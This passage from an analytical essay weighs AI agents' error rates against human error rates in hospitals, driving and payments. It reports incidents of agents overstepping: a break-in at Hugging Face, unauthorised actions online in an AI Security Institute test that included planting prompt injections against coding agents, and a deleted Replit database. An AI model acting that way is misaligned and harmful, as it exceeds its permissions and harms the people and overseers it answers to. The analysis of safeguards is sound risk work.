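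Much of this is OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the three couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their remit didn't include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks investigators should ask that question after such incidents and, according to The Decoder, that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

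### Ten runs out of 122

Incident reports seldom include the number of times nothing went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published both the number of runs with problems and the total after an incident of its own in late July 2026. It found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

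Agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, a form of prompt injection in which the agent is the attacker. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the figures come from tests in which the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents did not break out of their test environment. Their attempts failed and caused no harm that the institute knows of, according to its technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026).

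Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4.5% to 14.4% (the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion). Even that range is more precise than the data justify, because it treats the runs as repeats of one experiment when they involved seven different models.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the ten runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the remaining five models took none. If the institute divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 acted outside its authority in roughly half of them. A model with no such actions in 17 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. The 8.2% therefore doesn't describe any particular model, and it isn't the rate at which a customer-service agent with its filters on would break into a system.

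### Agents in bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks were finding unvetted AI agents inside their customers' accounts. Her sources said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank official expressed grave concern about steps that could affect customers' money.

Mills later told CBS News that these agents were largely following their users' instructions, and that customers had given them passwords in breach of the banks' terms. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected that such activity was "in no way" a cyberattack. Such an agent acts within the authority its user gave it but outside what the bank allows. Cases where the user hadn't agreed either fit the definition of overreach more closely, such as when an agent phoned a bank with a complaint without asking the account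 holder first.

The evidence of harm is thin. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move clients' money. That is a small number for a firm of its size. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could automatically move a household's cash to wherever it earns the most interest, which could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate.

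Many banks can't tell whether an agent is doing what its user asked, which supports premise A2. Mills quotes an executive who struggles even to distinguish an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue. Until banks can do this, they can't measure how often agents overstep their authority, so they can't show that it is rare.

Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that several banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. All the major US banks use agents, in areas including payments, and none had suffered an incident of this kind. This counts in the agents' favour, but a lack of incidents is weaker evidence when the people monitoring agents find overreach hard to recognise.

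### Tests with the protections off

Defenders of agents can fairly object that the most alarming cases come from tests run with protections removed. This is true of all 19 actions that the AI Security Institute reported and of much of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions in the same test could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

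A hundredfold drop is a big improvement, but whether it is enough depends on the starting rate, and OpenAI's post gives the ratio but neither rate. If one run in 20 went wrong before, about one in 2,000 would go wrong afterwards. A company running 10,000 such tasks a day would still have about five incidents daily, although few companies give their agents hacking tasks this hard.

The objection also applies to only part of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had tested and validated the barrier between the agents and the internet and left it in place, and the agents got past it. The objection doesn't apply to the Replit database, the fitness class, the deleted inbox or the calls to banks, since those agents were working for ordinary users. Apart from the database, though, the reported harm in those cases is fairly small. So most of the evidence that agents can do serious damage by overstepping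 comes from unprotected tests, while the known cases of overstepping in daily use are mostly smaller incidents.

### Employees overstep too

Employees also exceed their authority, and people fall for fraud. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to a Federal Trade Commission figure cited in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. It would be unreasonable to demand an agent that no fraudster could fool. But the total doesn't show how many attempts failed, and the victims were consumers rather than trained payment clerks. We therefore can't tell from it whether an agent would be fooled less often than the staff it replaces.

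The comparison with employees is less convincing for the Hugging Face attack. An employee who suspects that an action is unauthorised can ask a manager, and risks losing their job by going ahead. It would also be strange for more than nine in ten of an office's staff to join a break-in soon after hearing about it. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, Mannix (2026) instead uses the comparison to argue that risk managers should treat agents more like adversaries. Companies already limit what their staff can do, partly because they don't assume that everyone is honest.

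### Narrower permissions

Limits work best when the software enforces them. If Replit's assistant had been able to reach only a copy of the database, it would have done little harm by ignoring the freeze, whatever its reasons.

| Case | Were protections off for a test? | Would narrower permissions have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | No | Yes, with access only to a copy |
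| The deleted inbox | No | Yes, with no power to delete |
| The fitness class | No | Probably not, if the agent needed internet access to book |
| Hugging Face | Partly | The limits in place failed; stronger isolation might have held |
| The AI Security Institute's test | Yes | Yes, with no internet access |
| Unapproved calls to banks | No | Only if the agent had no way to make calls |

Banks are following this approach with customers' agents. Many allow or plan to allow read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. Read-only access wouldn't stop an agent from phoning the call centre, because the call doesn't go through the account. The trading company Robinhood lets agents act, but it keeps the money they can use in a separate account, sets limits and provides a kill switch. If a customer puts $500 into such an account and the agent can't borrow or draw on anything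 else, the most it can lose is $500, whether it misreads an instruction, exceeds its authority or is deceived by a fraudster. This limits the loss as A1 requires, even if nobody knows how often the agent will go wrong.

The banks in the Reuters report are restricting their own agents' credentials, limiting how long an agent can work, and keeping passwords and activity records out of its reach. They are also preparing to work without an agent if they have to shut it down. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* cites one source who described tests of backup processes for loan processing and fraud detection. It also quotes a warning from Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US bank regulator, that agents can behave in ways after deployment that testing didn't reveal. Limits that hold whatever an agent does are useful because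 nobody has to predict its behaviour first.

These remedies weaken premise A3, that the available checks don't close the gap, but only for some tasks. A cap works when someone can say in advance what the largest safe action is, such as a £50 refund or a maximum dose. Limiting an agent also makes it less useful. With read-only access, it can notice that the electricity bill is due but can't pay it. Some jobs also require a dangerous permission, since an agent that repairs a live database may have to delete corrupted records, and the same permission would let it delete good ones.

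## How often people fail, and whether that is the right yardstick

A cap on refunds limits what an agent can lose, but leaves open how well the agent has to perform under the cap. Defenders of agents respond by comparing them with the people who do the work now. Premise B1 is that existing processes fail often, and B2 is that their record is the standard an agent should have to meet. Medicine is a good test of B1 because doctors have counted their own mistakes for decades.

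### Missed diagnoses and harm in hospitals

In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimate that about 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year after a missed or delayed diagnosis of a dangerous disease. They counted new cases of major vascular diseases, infections and cancers in national records, multiplied them by error and harm rates from clinical studies, and scaled up the result to cover other diseases. Their plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting cases lowers the estimate to 549,000.

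On average, doctors missed or delayed 11.1% of the diagnoses, and 4.4% of the patients with these diseases suffered serious harm as a result. The miss rate was 1.5% for heart attacks, 17.5% for strokes and 62.1% for spinal abscesses, which are pockets of infection near the spinal cord. Medical experts generally think an acceptable miss rate for dangerous diseases is below 0.5% to 1%. By that standard, B1 is true even for heart attacks.

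However, Newman-Toker and colleagues also calculate that a person who visits a doctor for any reason has less than a 0.1% chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis. This is far below 11.1% because most visits don't involve a dangerous disease. Someone selling a diagnostic agent could accurately quote the higher figure and someone defending doctors the lower one, so an agent's error rate has to use the same denominator as the human rate. If one visitor in 200 has a dangerous disease, an agent that tells everyone they don't have one is right 99.5% of the time.

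Hospital treatment causes harm too. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) examined a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses searched the records for signs of harm, and physicians judged what had happened. At least one adverse event, meaning harm from the care itself, occurred in 23.6% of admissions. Most of these events weren't preventable, such as a bad reaction to a correctly chosen drug. A preventable event occurred in 6.8% of admissions, and a serious preventable event in 1.0%.

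| What researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or delayed diagnosis | Patients with a dangerous disease | 11.1% |
| Serious harm after a misdiagnosis | Patients with a dangerous disease | 4.4% |
| Serious harm after a misdiagnosis | All healthcare visits | Under 0.1% |
| Preventable harm from care | Massachusetts hospital admissions | 6.8% |
| Serious preventable harm from care | Massachusetts hospital admissions | 1.0% |

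Such rates also depend on how hard the reviewers look. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) reviewed eight earlier studies and found a median adverse event rate of 9.2%, less than half the Massachusetts figure. Estimates vary even more for diagnostic errors that harmed hospital patients. The pooled rate across 22 studies covering 80,026 patients was 0.7%, but *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found such harm in 43 of 347 patients, or about 12%. The hospitals and patients differed, but care is unlikely to have differed by a factor of 18.

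Doctors and agents are hard to compare fairly because reviewers can find a doctor's mistake only if it left a trace in the record, while software can log everything an agent does. A hospital could therefore find more mistakes by its agent than by its doctors even if the agent made fewer.

### The dispute over deaths

The best-known figure for medical error rests on much weaker evidence than these do. *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) estimated that it causes 251,454 deaths a year in American hospitals and called it the third leading cause of death in the United States.

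Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, reply that this was a simple average of four earlier estimates. Three came from small samples in which reviewers linked 9, 12 and 14 deaths to harm from care, and none of the three had a stated method for judging whether the harm caused the death. For example, a patient who died of organ failure may have had a rash from an antibiotic that the doctors should have known to avoid, but that error probably didn't cause the death. The fourth estimate, from a company that sells hospital ratings, implied that more than half of all deaths in US hospitals were preventable.

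The Massachusetts study found too few preventable deaths to support a precise national estimate. Bates and colleagues found one among 2,809 admissions. Applying that rate to the roughly 36 million hospital stays in the US each year would give about 13,000 deaths, but with only one death observed, the 95% range would run from about 300 to 71,000.

Reviewers who examine individual hospital deaths usually judge that better care would have prevented fewer than 5% of them. In the largest study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, the figure was 3.6%. With about 700,000 US hospital deaths a year, that rate would mean 25,000 preventable deaths, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's number. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues later pooled eight studies and got 3.1%, or about 22,000 deaths. Reviewers expected only about 7,000 of those patients to live more than three months otherwise. Rodwin told Medical Xpress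 (2020) that the pooled studies came from Canada and Europe, so even this lower figure is an extrapolation.

Newman-Toker and colleagues argue that the low estimates come from undercounting diagnostic errors. They have a point, since hospitals do few autopsies and a reviewer can't easily find a disease that nobody diagnosed. They attribute about 105,000 deaths of hospital patients a year to misdiagnosis alone, but concede that nobody knows how many of these patients a prompt diagnosis would have saved. The number of preventable deaths is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least four.

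Even 22,000 deaths a year would make B1 true of hospitals. But a hospital couldn't use that figure to decide whether to let an agent set doses, because a national total doesn't show how often any particular task goes wrong.

### Why "94% of crashes" is misleading

People who favour self-driving cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, an article from the American research organisation RAND, has a section headed "Most Crashes Are Caused by Human Error". The 94% comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose investigators studied 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007. They gave each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it, and in 94% of crashes they assigned that reason to the driver. When the agency published the figure in 2015, it warned readers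 not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

Suppose a driver brakes too late on an unlit bend in the rain. The late braking is the critical reason for the crash, but a street lamp or a lower speed limit might also have prevented it. Replacing drivers with machines wouldn't necessarily prevent 94% of crashes, because some of the other causes would remain and the machines would make mistakes of their own.

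The figure is also a share of crashes, not a rate, so it doesn't measure how often drivers make mistakes or how many crashes they avoid. When people do all the driving, they will have had the last chance to prevent almost every crash, however well they drive. Similarly, if a company blames staff for 90% of its data losses, that figure doesn't show whether an agent would cause fewer losses or more.

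### How often one person slips

Engineers in dangerous industries need error rates for single tasks, so they developed human reliability analysis. One of its founding texts is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Their method, THERP, breaks a job into steps and estimates the chance of an error at each step, the chance that nobody will notice it, and the consequences of an unnoticed error.

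A quicker method, HEART, dates from 1985. It starts with a standard error probability for each of several kinds of task. This is 16% for a complex task that needs a lot of understanding and skill, 2% for a routine and well-practised one, and 0.04% for a completely familiar one that a trained person does several times an hour. The analyst then multiplies the probability by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

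factor = (E − 1) × P + 1

Here E is the most the condition can multiply the error rate by, and P is the fraction of that effect that applies. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give E as about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure and up to 4 for distraction. A clerk might have a 2% error rate on a routine task. If a fifth of the time-pressure effect applies, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, and the error rate rises to 6%. If half of the distraction effect also applies, the factor for distraction is (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the rate reaches 15%.

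These numbers are rough. Bell and Williams reviewed some 25,000 papers and other sources and found only 180 papers with error data that met their criteria. Williams invented HEART, and his company helped pay for the review. The analyst also has to choose P by judgment. Swain and Guttmann recommended their probabilities for comparing ways of running a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". In a report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers compared predictions from a shortened version of THERP with how plant operators did in requalification exams. The predictions were off by a factor of two on average. With a method like that, a company can tell whether its clerks err about once in 100 times or once in 1,000, but not whether an agent with a 0.8% error rate is better than a clerk with a 1% rate.

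The methods are more useful for assessing the "foreseeable" part of A1. Bell and Williams report that people are about 2.4 times as likely to make an error at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. A hospital can respond by adding checks on the night shift or by moving risky work to the day. Companies know much less about the conditions under which their agents fail, and Rabanser and colleagues found that an agent's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it will fail. So people's failures may be easier to foresee than agents' failures, even on tasks where people fail more often.

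People do badly on consistency. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, so a customer might be quoted £725 by one underwriter and £1,275 by another for the same policy.

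This is the nearest human counterpart to running an agent on the same task several times, although repeated runs measure how much one agent's answers vary, and the company measured how much different people disagree. The company also couldn't calculate an error rate, because nobody knew the correct price. If one very consistent agent did all the pricing, a customer would get the same quote every time, but every quote could be too low.

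### What gets past the checks

Other people usually check an underwriter's quote or a clerk's payment before a mistake in it can do harm. The process error rate, which is how often a wrong result gets past all the checks, can therefore be far lower than the worker's own error rate. The next table shows this for a company that makes 10,000 payments a month.

| Who does the work | Slips | Checker misses | Wrong payments sent | Process error rate |
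|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 1% | No checker | 100 | 1% |
| Clerk and an independent checker | 1% | One in ten | 10 | 0.1% |
| Clerk and a checker who shares the clerk's assumptions | 1% | Half | 50 | 0.5% |
| Agent alone | 0.5% | No checker | 50 | 0.5% |
| Agent and an independent checker | 0.5% | One in ten | 5 | 0.05% |

The agent makes half as many errors as the clerk. If the company replaces only the clerk, and the checker catches the agent's errors as well as the clerk's, the number of wrong payments falls from 10 to 5. If the company also drops the independent checker to save money, the number rises to 50. An agent that replaces both the clerk and the checker needs an error rate below 0.1% to improve on the old process, although a salesperson will probably compare it with the clerk's 1%. If the old process used the like-minded checker, the agent alone would let through as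 many wrong payments as before.

Even a careful checker can miss half of all errors if they share the assumptions of the person they are checking. If a clerk and a checker both wrongly believe that a supplier has changed its bank account, the checker will approve a payment to the wrong account however carefully they read it. Swain and Guttmann sort the dependence between two people's errors into five levels, from zero to complete. In THERP, the chance that the second person fails after the first has failed is (1 + p)/2 at high dependence, where p is the second person's normal failure rate. A checker who normally misses 10% of errors would then miss 55%.

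The psychologist James Reason drew this kind of process as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of defence, such as a pharmacist's check or an alarm, and each has holes. Most errors pass through a hole in one slice and stop at the next, and harm occurs only when holes in every slice line up. Some holes are slips by the people doing the work, which Reason called active failures. Others are latent conditions, such as short staffing or a confusing form, which managers and designers may have created years earlier.

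Suppose a doctor prescribes the wrong dose 1% of the time, and the prescribing software, the pharmacist and the nurse each miss one wrong dose in ten. If their failures are independent, one prescription in 100,000 reaches the patient with the wrong dose. But if someone has entered the wrong weight for the patient, all four may rely on it, and the later checks then give almost no protection. This is one reason it is misleading to blame the last person in the chain, as people do with the 94% of crashes.

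An agent that reads the record, works out the dose and sends it to the infusion pump could remove several layers of checking at once, and the hospital may not know how many errors those layers catch. *Global Trends and Forecast of the Burden of Adverse Effects* notes in its introduction that many medical errors probably went undetected in the past because another layer made up for them before they caused harm. If nobody counts the wrong doses that a pharmacist catches, the pharmacist can look like an unnecessary expense until the agent has taken over.

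The Massachusetts hospital figures cover harm that occurred despite the checks, so they are already close to error rates for the whole process, checks included. Doctors and nurses must have made more slips than these figures show.

### Four yardsticks

Besides the existing process, people compare agents with the average worker, some multiple of human performance, or a fixed limit. These standards differ greatly for the company with the clerk and the independent checker.

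| Yardstick | Wrong payments allowed per million | Where it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| The average worker | 10,000 | The agent replaces one worker and all the checks stay |
| The whole existing process | 1,000 | The agent replaces the worker and the checks |
| Five times better than the process | 200 | The measured error rates are uncertain, or the public won't accept a tie |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | A single failure could kill many people |

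Of these, the whole process is the best default yardstick, because a company deciding whether to use an agent is choosing between two ways of getting the work done. It should compare everything that goes wrong under each. If the checks stay, the comparison should include them under both arrangements. Comparing the agent with the average worker is then a sensible shortcut, as long as the checks work equally well for both.

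Those who reject B2 can reply that a hospital could improve its current process instead of giving an agent authority. Doctors miss 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes, which suggests that a determined effort might bring the stroke figure down. Rodwin similarly said that the older, higher estimates of hospital deaths may have led to more oversight and so to fewer errors. The agent should therefore be compared with the best process the hospital could realistically have for the same money, which might be the current staff plus an agent that only points out possible mistakes.

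A fixed limit avoids arguments about which process to compare with. The usual example is aviation's one-in-a-billion target, but that target itself comes from the record of existing aircraft. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. So the limit applies to one kind of equipment failure, not to the whole flight, and it excludes pilots' mistakes.

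A limit can also cause harm if it applies only to machines. Suppose the existing process injures one patient in 1,000, an agent would injure one in 10,000, and the limit is one in 100,000. The agent is rejected, so patients keep facing ten times the risk they would face with it. Doctors would fail a fixed limit too. They miss 11.1% of dangerous diseases, and experts consider a miss rate of 1% barely acceptable, but nobody concludes that hospitals should close. Anyone who uses A1 as an absolute standard should explain why it applies to agents but not to the people they would replace.

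One possible explanation is that the public wants it that way. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people about traffic risks of different sizes, some from human drivers and some from self-driving cars, and compared the risk levels that equal shares of people would accept. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one-hundredth of today's.

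Survey answers may not predict what people do once a product is cheap and convenient. But a government can't ignore them, because people who distrust a service may refuse to use it even if it is safer. Requiring a wide margin of improvement also makes sense when the evidence is thin. If a small trial suggests that an agent causes half as much harm as the staff, the agent could easily still be more harmful than they are. A hospital that demands a fivefold improvement is less likely to be misled by chance.

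The margin is harder to justify once the rates are well known. If the existing process seriously harms 1,000 people a year and an agent would harm 500, waiting for one that would harm only 200 means 500 more people are harmed each year of the delay. The delay could still be defensible if the agent's errors were worse in kind, for instance if they affected many people at once or nobody would answer for them.

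### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to measure the harm from such a delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study of self-driving cars. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they modelled 500 scenarios that varied in how soon the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast the cars improve. They compared allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

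Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the permissive policy of introducing the vehicles sooner saved more lives in the short term in nearly all the scenarios. In the long term, waiting did not save more lives in any scenario, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster when people use them. Suppose a process harms 1,000 people a year and an agent would harm 10% fewer. After ten years of laboratory work, the agent would harm 90% fewer, but it would reach that level in five years if people were already using it. A country that starts using it now would prevent 100 harms a year for five years and then 900 a year for the next five, or 5,000 in total. If use didn't speed up the improvement, starting now would prevent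 100 harms a year, or 1,000 over the decade, so faster learning accounts for four-fifths of the benefit.

Agents may be able to learn without being given authority. A car has to drive on real roads to gain much of its experience, but a hospital can let an agent propose doses and compare them with what the doctors prescribed. This would provide many of the same lessons without exposing patients to the agent's mistakes, though it wouldn't show what happens when a patient receives one of the agent's unusual doses. Even so, waiting to give agents authority probably does less harm in work of this kind than in driving.

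Kalra and Groves also assume the cars really are safer when they go on sale. A 10% advantage is hard to measure, and an agent that seems 10% better could be 10% worse. In the same example, it would then harm 100 more people a year until someone noticed. An early disaster might also frighten people away from later, much better versions. These are reasons to ask for solid evidence that the agent is better, but not to wait until it is nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves's argument is strongest when the existing process does a lot of harm, the agent is clearly better, and a mistake in judging it would be easy to reverse.

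### When the alternative is no service

Sometimes there is no existing process, as when a village has no doctor or a tenant facing eviction has no lawyer. Neil Chilson made the same point about everyday chores. In such cases, an agent that would be unacceptable in a city hospital might seem better than nothing.

But people rarely do nothing. Suppose that 100 people in the village develop a dangerous disease, and that 60 of them would feel ill enough to travel to a distant hospital in time. An agent catches 50 of the 100 and tells the other 50 that they are fine. If everyone follows its advice, 50 people reach the hospital in time, ten fewer than without the agent. If the people it missed ignore its advice and travel as they would have without it, 30 of them also get there in time, for a total of 80. So whether this agent saves lives depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how people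 react to them.

A company can improve the odds by letting the agent tell people to go to hospital but never to stay at home, though the agent will then send some healthy people on a long and expensive journey.

The lack of a service may also be temporary. If the health ministry was about to send a nurse to the village but cancels the post because the agent is cheaper, the agent has replaced the nurse, so the fair comparison is between the diseases it detects and those the nurse would have detected.

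## Why equal error rates can carry unequal risk

Counting errors tests only half of premise B3. The other half is that agents' failures are no worse than those of the existing process. Suppose a company's staff and its agent each send one wrong payment in 1,000. The agent could still be riskier if its errors all come on the same day, if it makes hundreds before anyone notices, if the usual checks don't catch them, or if nobody is accountable for them.

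### A thousand failures in one day

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a system that is down one day in 1,000. If the systems fail independently, about one is down on an average day. No system is down on 37% of days, and ten or more are down on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose all 1,000 hospitals run copies of one agent, and the copies fail only because of a fault they share. Each hospital's system is still down one day in 1,000, but all of them are down on the same day.

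| Source of the failures | Average failures a day | Days with no failure | How often all 1,000 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site's own faults | 1 | 37% | Practically never |
| Half from sites' own faults, half from a shared fault | 1 | 61% | About every 5.5 years |
| One shared fault | 1 | 99.9% | About every 2.7 years |

Every row has the same average error rate, but the risk to urgent patients differs. When failures are independent, a hospital whose system is down can almost always send urgent patients to a neighbouring hospital, but a shared fault takes down the neighbour's system too.

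A trial can easily miss a shared fault. If all 1,000 hospitals tried the agent for 100 days, they would have a 90% chance of recording no failures, whereas systems that failed independently would produce about 100. If the hospitals saw no failures, they would probably conclude that the agent was close to perfect.

Investors make the same distinction when they say that owning many shares protects them from one company's bad luck but not from a market crash. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies it to agents, using illustrative numbers rather than real market data. The paper concludes that backups, monitoring and the ability to reverse an action reduce only the local part of the risk. That seems too strong for work like refunds. If a thousand shops send wrong refunds on the same day and can correct them all within a week, this costs them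 little more than a thousand separate errors would. Clustered errors matter most where sites depend on each other's spare capacity, or where harm becomes permanent before help arrives.

### Whether different models fail differently

A hospital group could try to avoid a shared fault by buying agents from several suppliers, but this helps only if the suppliers' models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so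 did accurate models from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models chose each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would produce. The excess was modest. On a scale with a maximum of 1, it was 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' texts together. Whether the texts had similar meanings made almost no difference.

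Shared errors limit the gain from having several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were often outvoted. Voting did somewhat better in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which tested programs written by 12 models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given.

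Copies of one model add even less. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of r, together they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a hundred only about 1.5. Errors can also be correlated between models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data.

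A weakness shared by every copy of an agent makes 1,000 sites fail on the same day only if something triggers it everywhere at once, such as a new version of the model, a change to a drug database or an attacker who sends every copy the same hidden instruction. Otherwise the failures are scattered. If every copy gives the wrong dose to patients with a rare enzyme deficiency, for example, those patients arrive at different hospitals on different days. An outage at the supplier would also stop every copy, whatever the model's weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats dependence on a few model and cloud suppliers as a separate risk from agents that behave alike. A hospital group that can't find models with different weaknesses can still update its sites on different days.

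### People and ordinary software also fail together

People share textbooks, training and habits, so their errors aren't independent either. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. In a million tests of 48 programs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Even with these shared errors, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

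In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) took programs that people had submitted to an online judge before AI models could write code and added programs from 14 models. They tested the programs in pairs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. If each program fails once in 10,000 tries and the failures are independent, a pair fails 10,000 times less often than a single program. On one of the three puzzles, pairs of human programs failed only 168 times less often, pairs of AI programs about 3,300 times and mixed pairs about 6,300 times. On another puzzle, human pairs did better than AI pairs when only the most reliable programs were compared. The exact multiples are uncertain because they can depend on a single remaining fault, but the results don't support the idea that people always fail more independently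 than models.

However, these experiments compare many people with many models or agents, while a thousand sites that run one agent are more like a thousand branches with the same clerk. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also provides some evidence that models' choices are much more alike than people's when neither has anything to gain from agreeing.

Ordinary software can fail everywhere at once too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Anyone who accepts B2 should count such failures as part of the existing process. But a hospital that replaces staff with an agent still needs computers to run the agent, so it remains exposed to the shared faults of its computers and adds those of the agent.

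Defenders of agents can also say that one repair fixes every copy. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a similar point about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If every employer ranks candidates with the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to find and remove because the results come from a single source. They also argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. That argument doesn't apply to outages, where the harm grows when many sites fail together.

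The CrowdStrike case shows the limits of a central repair. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew its update after 78 minutes. But many computers were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting, so they couldn't simply download a correction. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update. One repair will fix every copy of an agent only if the copies can still receive it, and it won't undo a dose that a patient has already received.

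### Mistakes at machine speed

An agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices the first one. Suppose a company has 10,000 payments to make, and a misunderstanding about tax makes 1% of them wrong. A supplier first complains after two working days. By then, clerks who together make 500 payments a day have sent 10 wrong ones, and they can correct the other 90 before sending them. An agent that makes all 10,000 payments in an hour has sent all 100 wrong ones by the time the supplier complains.

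The company can avoid most of this by giving up a little speed. If the agent makes 1,000 payments and waits two days for complaints before making the rest, it sends ten wrong payments, the same number as the clerks, and still finishes weeks ahead of them.

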